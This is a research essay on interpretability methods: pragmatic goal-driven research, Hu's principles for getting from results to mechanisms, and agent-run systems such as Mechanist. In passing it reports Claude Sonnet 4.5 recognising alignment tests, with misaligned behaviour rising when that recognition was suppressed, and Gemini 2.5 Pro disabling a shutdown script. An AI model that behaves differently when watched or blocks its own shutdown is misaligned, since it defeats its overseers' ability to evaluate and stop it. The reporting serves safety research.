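Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now recommends starting from a real goal, called a North Star, and then choosing a measurable problem, called a proxy task, where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for tying research to concrete safety goals. The main example comes from Anthropic, whose alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the model often recognised that it was being tested. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector.

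The team regrets how it studied SAEs in 2024. It spent much of the year improving the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity without knowing how much error would be acceptable for any purpose. It learned more from testing predictions that could fail, such as the one behind its comparison of SAEs with ordinary probes, which had disappointing results.

It also recommends trying the simplest method first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found a conflict between finishing its maths problems and allowing the shutdown. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team did not need to look inside the network.

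The team still explores, but it tries to find out within about two weeks whether a research direction is working. Lindsey's group at Anthropic explores more freely and uses objective tasks mainly to check the result at the end.

Critics think this emphasis on usefulness will crowd out discovery. One reader replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability has to compete on a metric with methods that need fewer resources, only work that beats them survives, whether or not it brings understanding. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should do undirected science, but thinks too many already prefer it.

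The cases in this report partly support the critics. The curve-detector team expected its work to take a week, but it took months. The DeepMind team is also wary of toy models, but tiny networks let researchers show what was wrong with the matrix account of group multiplication. The time limits would be a mistake if most findings that later proved useful came from projects that still had no proxy task after their first few weeks.

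### From an observation to a mechanism

However researchers choose a problem, they still have to get from a result to an explanation. Hu and colleagues offer five principles for doing this, plus a warning about measurement that applies to all of them. One of Shilov's groups of neurons is simple enough to illustrate the whole framework. It consists of six neurons in six layers that help Llama continue after the word "an". The model normally continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but without the group its top prediction is "crucial".

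One warning is that every result depends on how researchers measured it. Shilov and colleagues measured damage with KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities for the next token stay the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing nearly all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave only 3.15. One possible reason is that the neurons left after the smaller removal still promote words like "crucial", which fit the sentence but not the article. The size of the effect therefore depends on which other neurons are active. It may also depend on the researchers' choice to set the removed neurons to zero instead of to an average value.

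Hu's first principle is to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. The six-neuron group might be one important neuron and five minor ones. The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect on its own, with a mean divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six are missing. But removing it while the other five are present makes almost no difference, so the group is a better unit than the neuron. A single direction that all six neurons add to might be better still, and researchers could check this by comparing the vectors that the neurons write.

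The second principle is to distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses. A probe could detect "an" because the word is in the prompt. The ablation shows that the network uses these neurons, though not in every context. It has little effect after "to give you an", for instance, presumably because the phrase is so common that the model can predict "example" without them.

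The third principle is that knowing a component matters doesn't establish what it does. Shilov and colleagues describe the group's function as promoting words that start with a vowel, but this could depend on spelling or on sound. The two differ for "hour", which starts with a consonant letter but takes "an", and for "university", which starts with a vowel letter but takes "a". Activating the six neurons should favour "university" over "hour" if the group responds to spelling, and the reverse if it responds to sound. A test on ordinary words such as "essential" can't distinguish the two.

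The fourth principle is to study how the parts work together. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a motor area, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it didn't. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Shilov and colleagues found what they call "redundant voting" when they tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons. Removing any one had little effect, but removing those in layers 5, 12 and 14 together raised the divergence from 0.06 to 2.20. The early neurons may still work partly by activating the later ones, which researchers could test by removing the neuron in layer 5 and recording the one in layer 14.

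The last principle is to look for what stays the same under other conditions and then reconsider the unit of analysis. Shilov and colleagues studied only one model. If other models use different neurons but have the same kind of redundancy, the redundancy is the more general finding. Even within Llama, the redundancy isn't universal. Removing one neuron from a group that copies names from the prompt raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

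The framework works well for finding missing steps, but it doesn't help researchers decide whether "an" was worth studying. Hu and colleagues support it with past examples. A direct test would be to score published studies on the principles and check whether those that meet more of them replicate more often. If they don't, the framework is useful only for describing research.

### When agents run the experiments

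AI agents can now carry out much of this work. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use several agents in *NeuronScope* to explain neurons that respond to more than one concept. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes agents that find SAE features, then test and refine explanations of them.

*Mechanist* goes further by having agents choose the hypotheses. They draw on a graph of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a database of 43 million papers from 26 fields, so this is theory-first research on a very large scale. Other agents run the experiments, check the results and send weak hypotheses back for revision.

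The system's developers gave it the main claims of 16 papers, without the papers themselves, and asked it to test them. Human experts scored its work between 83% and 92% on four aspects of reliability, about 9 to 13 percentage points above Claude Code, a general coding agent. The literature graph also made the system's hypotheses more varied, as measured by how far apart they were in meaning.

The best-known precedent for one of Mechanist's findings was subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Mechanist trained a model on laboratory advice from another model that had been tuned to be unsafe, after filtering out all the unsafe advice. The trained model still gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions with text and images, compared with 18.3% after training on an ordinary model's advice. This result usefully extends the known effect,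 and the control makes it convincing.

The "belief heads" are less so. Mechanist told Pythia-1B, for example, that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it was in New Jersey. It then asked either where the final is or where James thinks it is. Ablating one head lowered accuracy on the belief question from 0.86 to 0.34. Ablating three others lowered accuracy on the factual question from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on the belief question to 1.00.

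Mechanist relates the effect of removing the three heads to the way people confuse their own beliefs with those of others. But the heads might only decide between what the prompt says and what the model remembers. If so, the model without them would repeat "Los Angeles" even when the question is about the world rather than what James believes. Replacing James with an outdated poster, which has no beliefs, would help separate the two accounts. The automated system seems to have moved from mechanism to interpretation as human researchers often do.

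Broad search makes more sense when experiments take little time and compute, but testing more hypotheses also produces more false findings. Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. If the experiments support 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, the agents will report 40 true findings and about 48 false ones. Stricter thresholds and repeated runs can remove most of these errors, but not a false hypothesis that passes only because it predicts the same result as its rival.

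Hypotheses that distinguish between rival explanations may therefore become scarcer relative to results. The evaluation of Mechanist rewarded hypotheses for being novel, important and testable, but rival hypotheses can all make the same testable prediction. Researchers could also ask agents for rival hypotheses. For each neuron group, one agent could write a label, another could write the best alternative, and both could suggest prompts for which the two predict different results. Running the ablations would take few resources. If the alternatives were mostly rewordings of the original label, people would still have to supply the good ones.

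Faster experiments could also help researchers develop taste, which Olah and Nanda both say is hard to learn because feedback is slow. Researchers would need to record what they expect before the agents report back. *Mechanist* recommends that people keep setting the goals and the criteria for success, even though the system can run without people.
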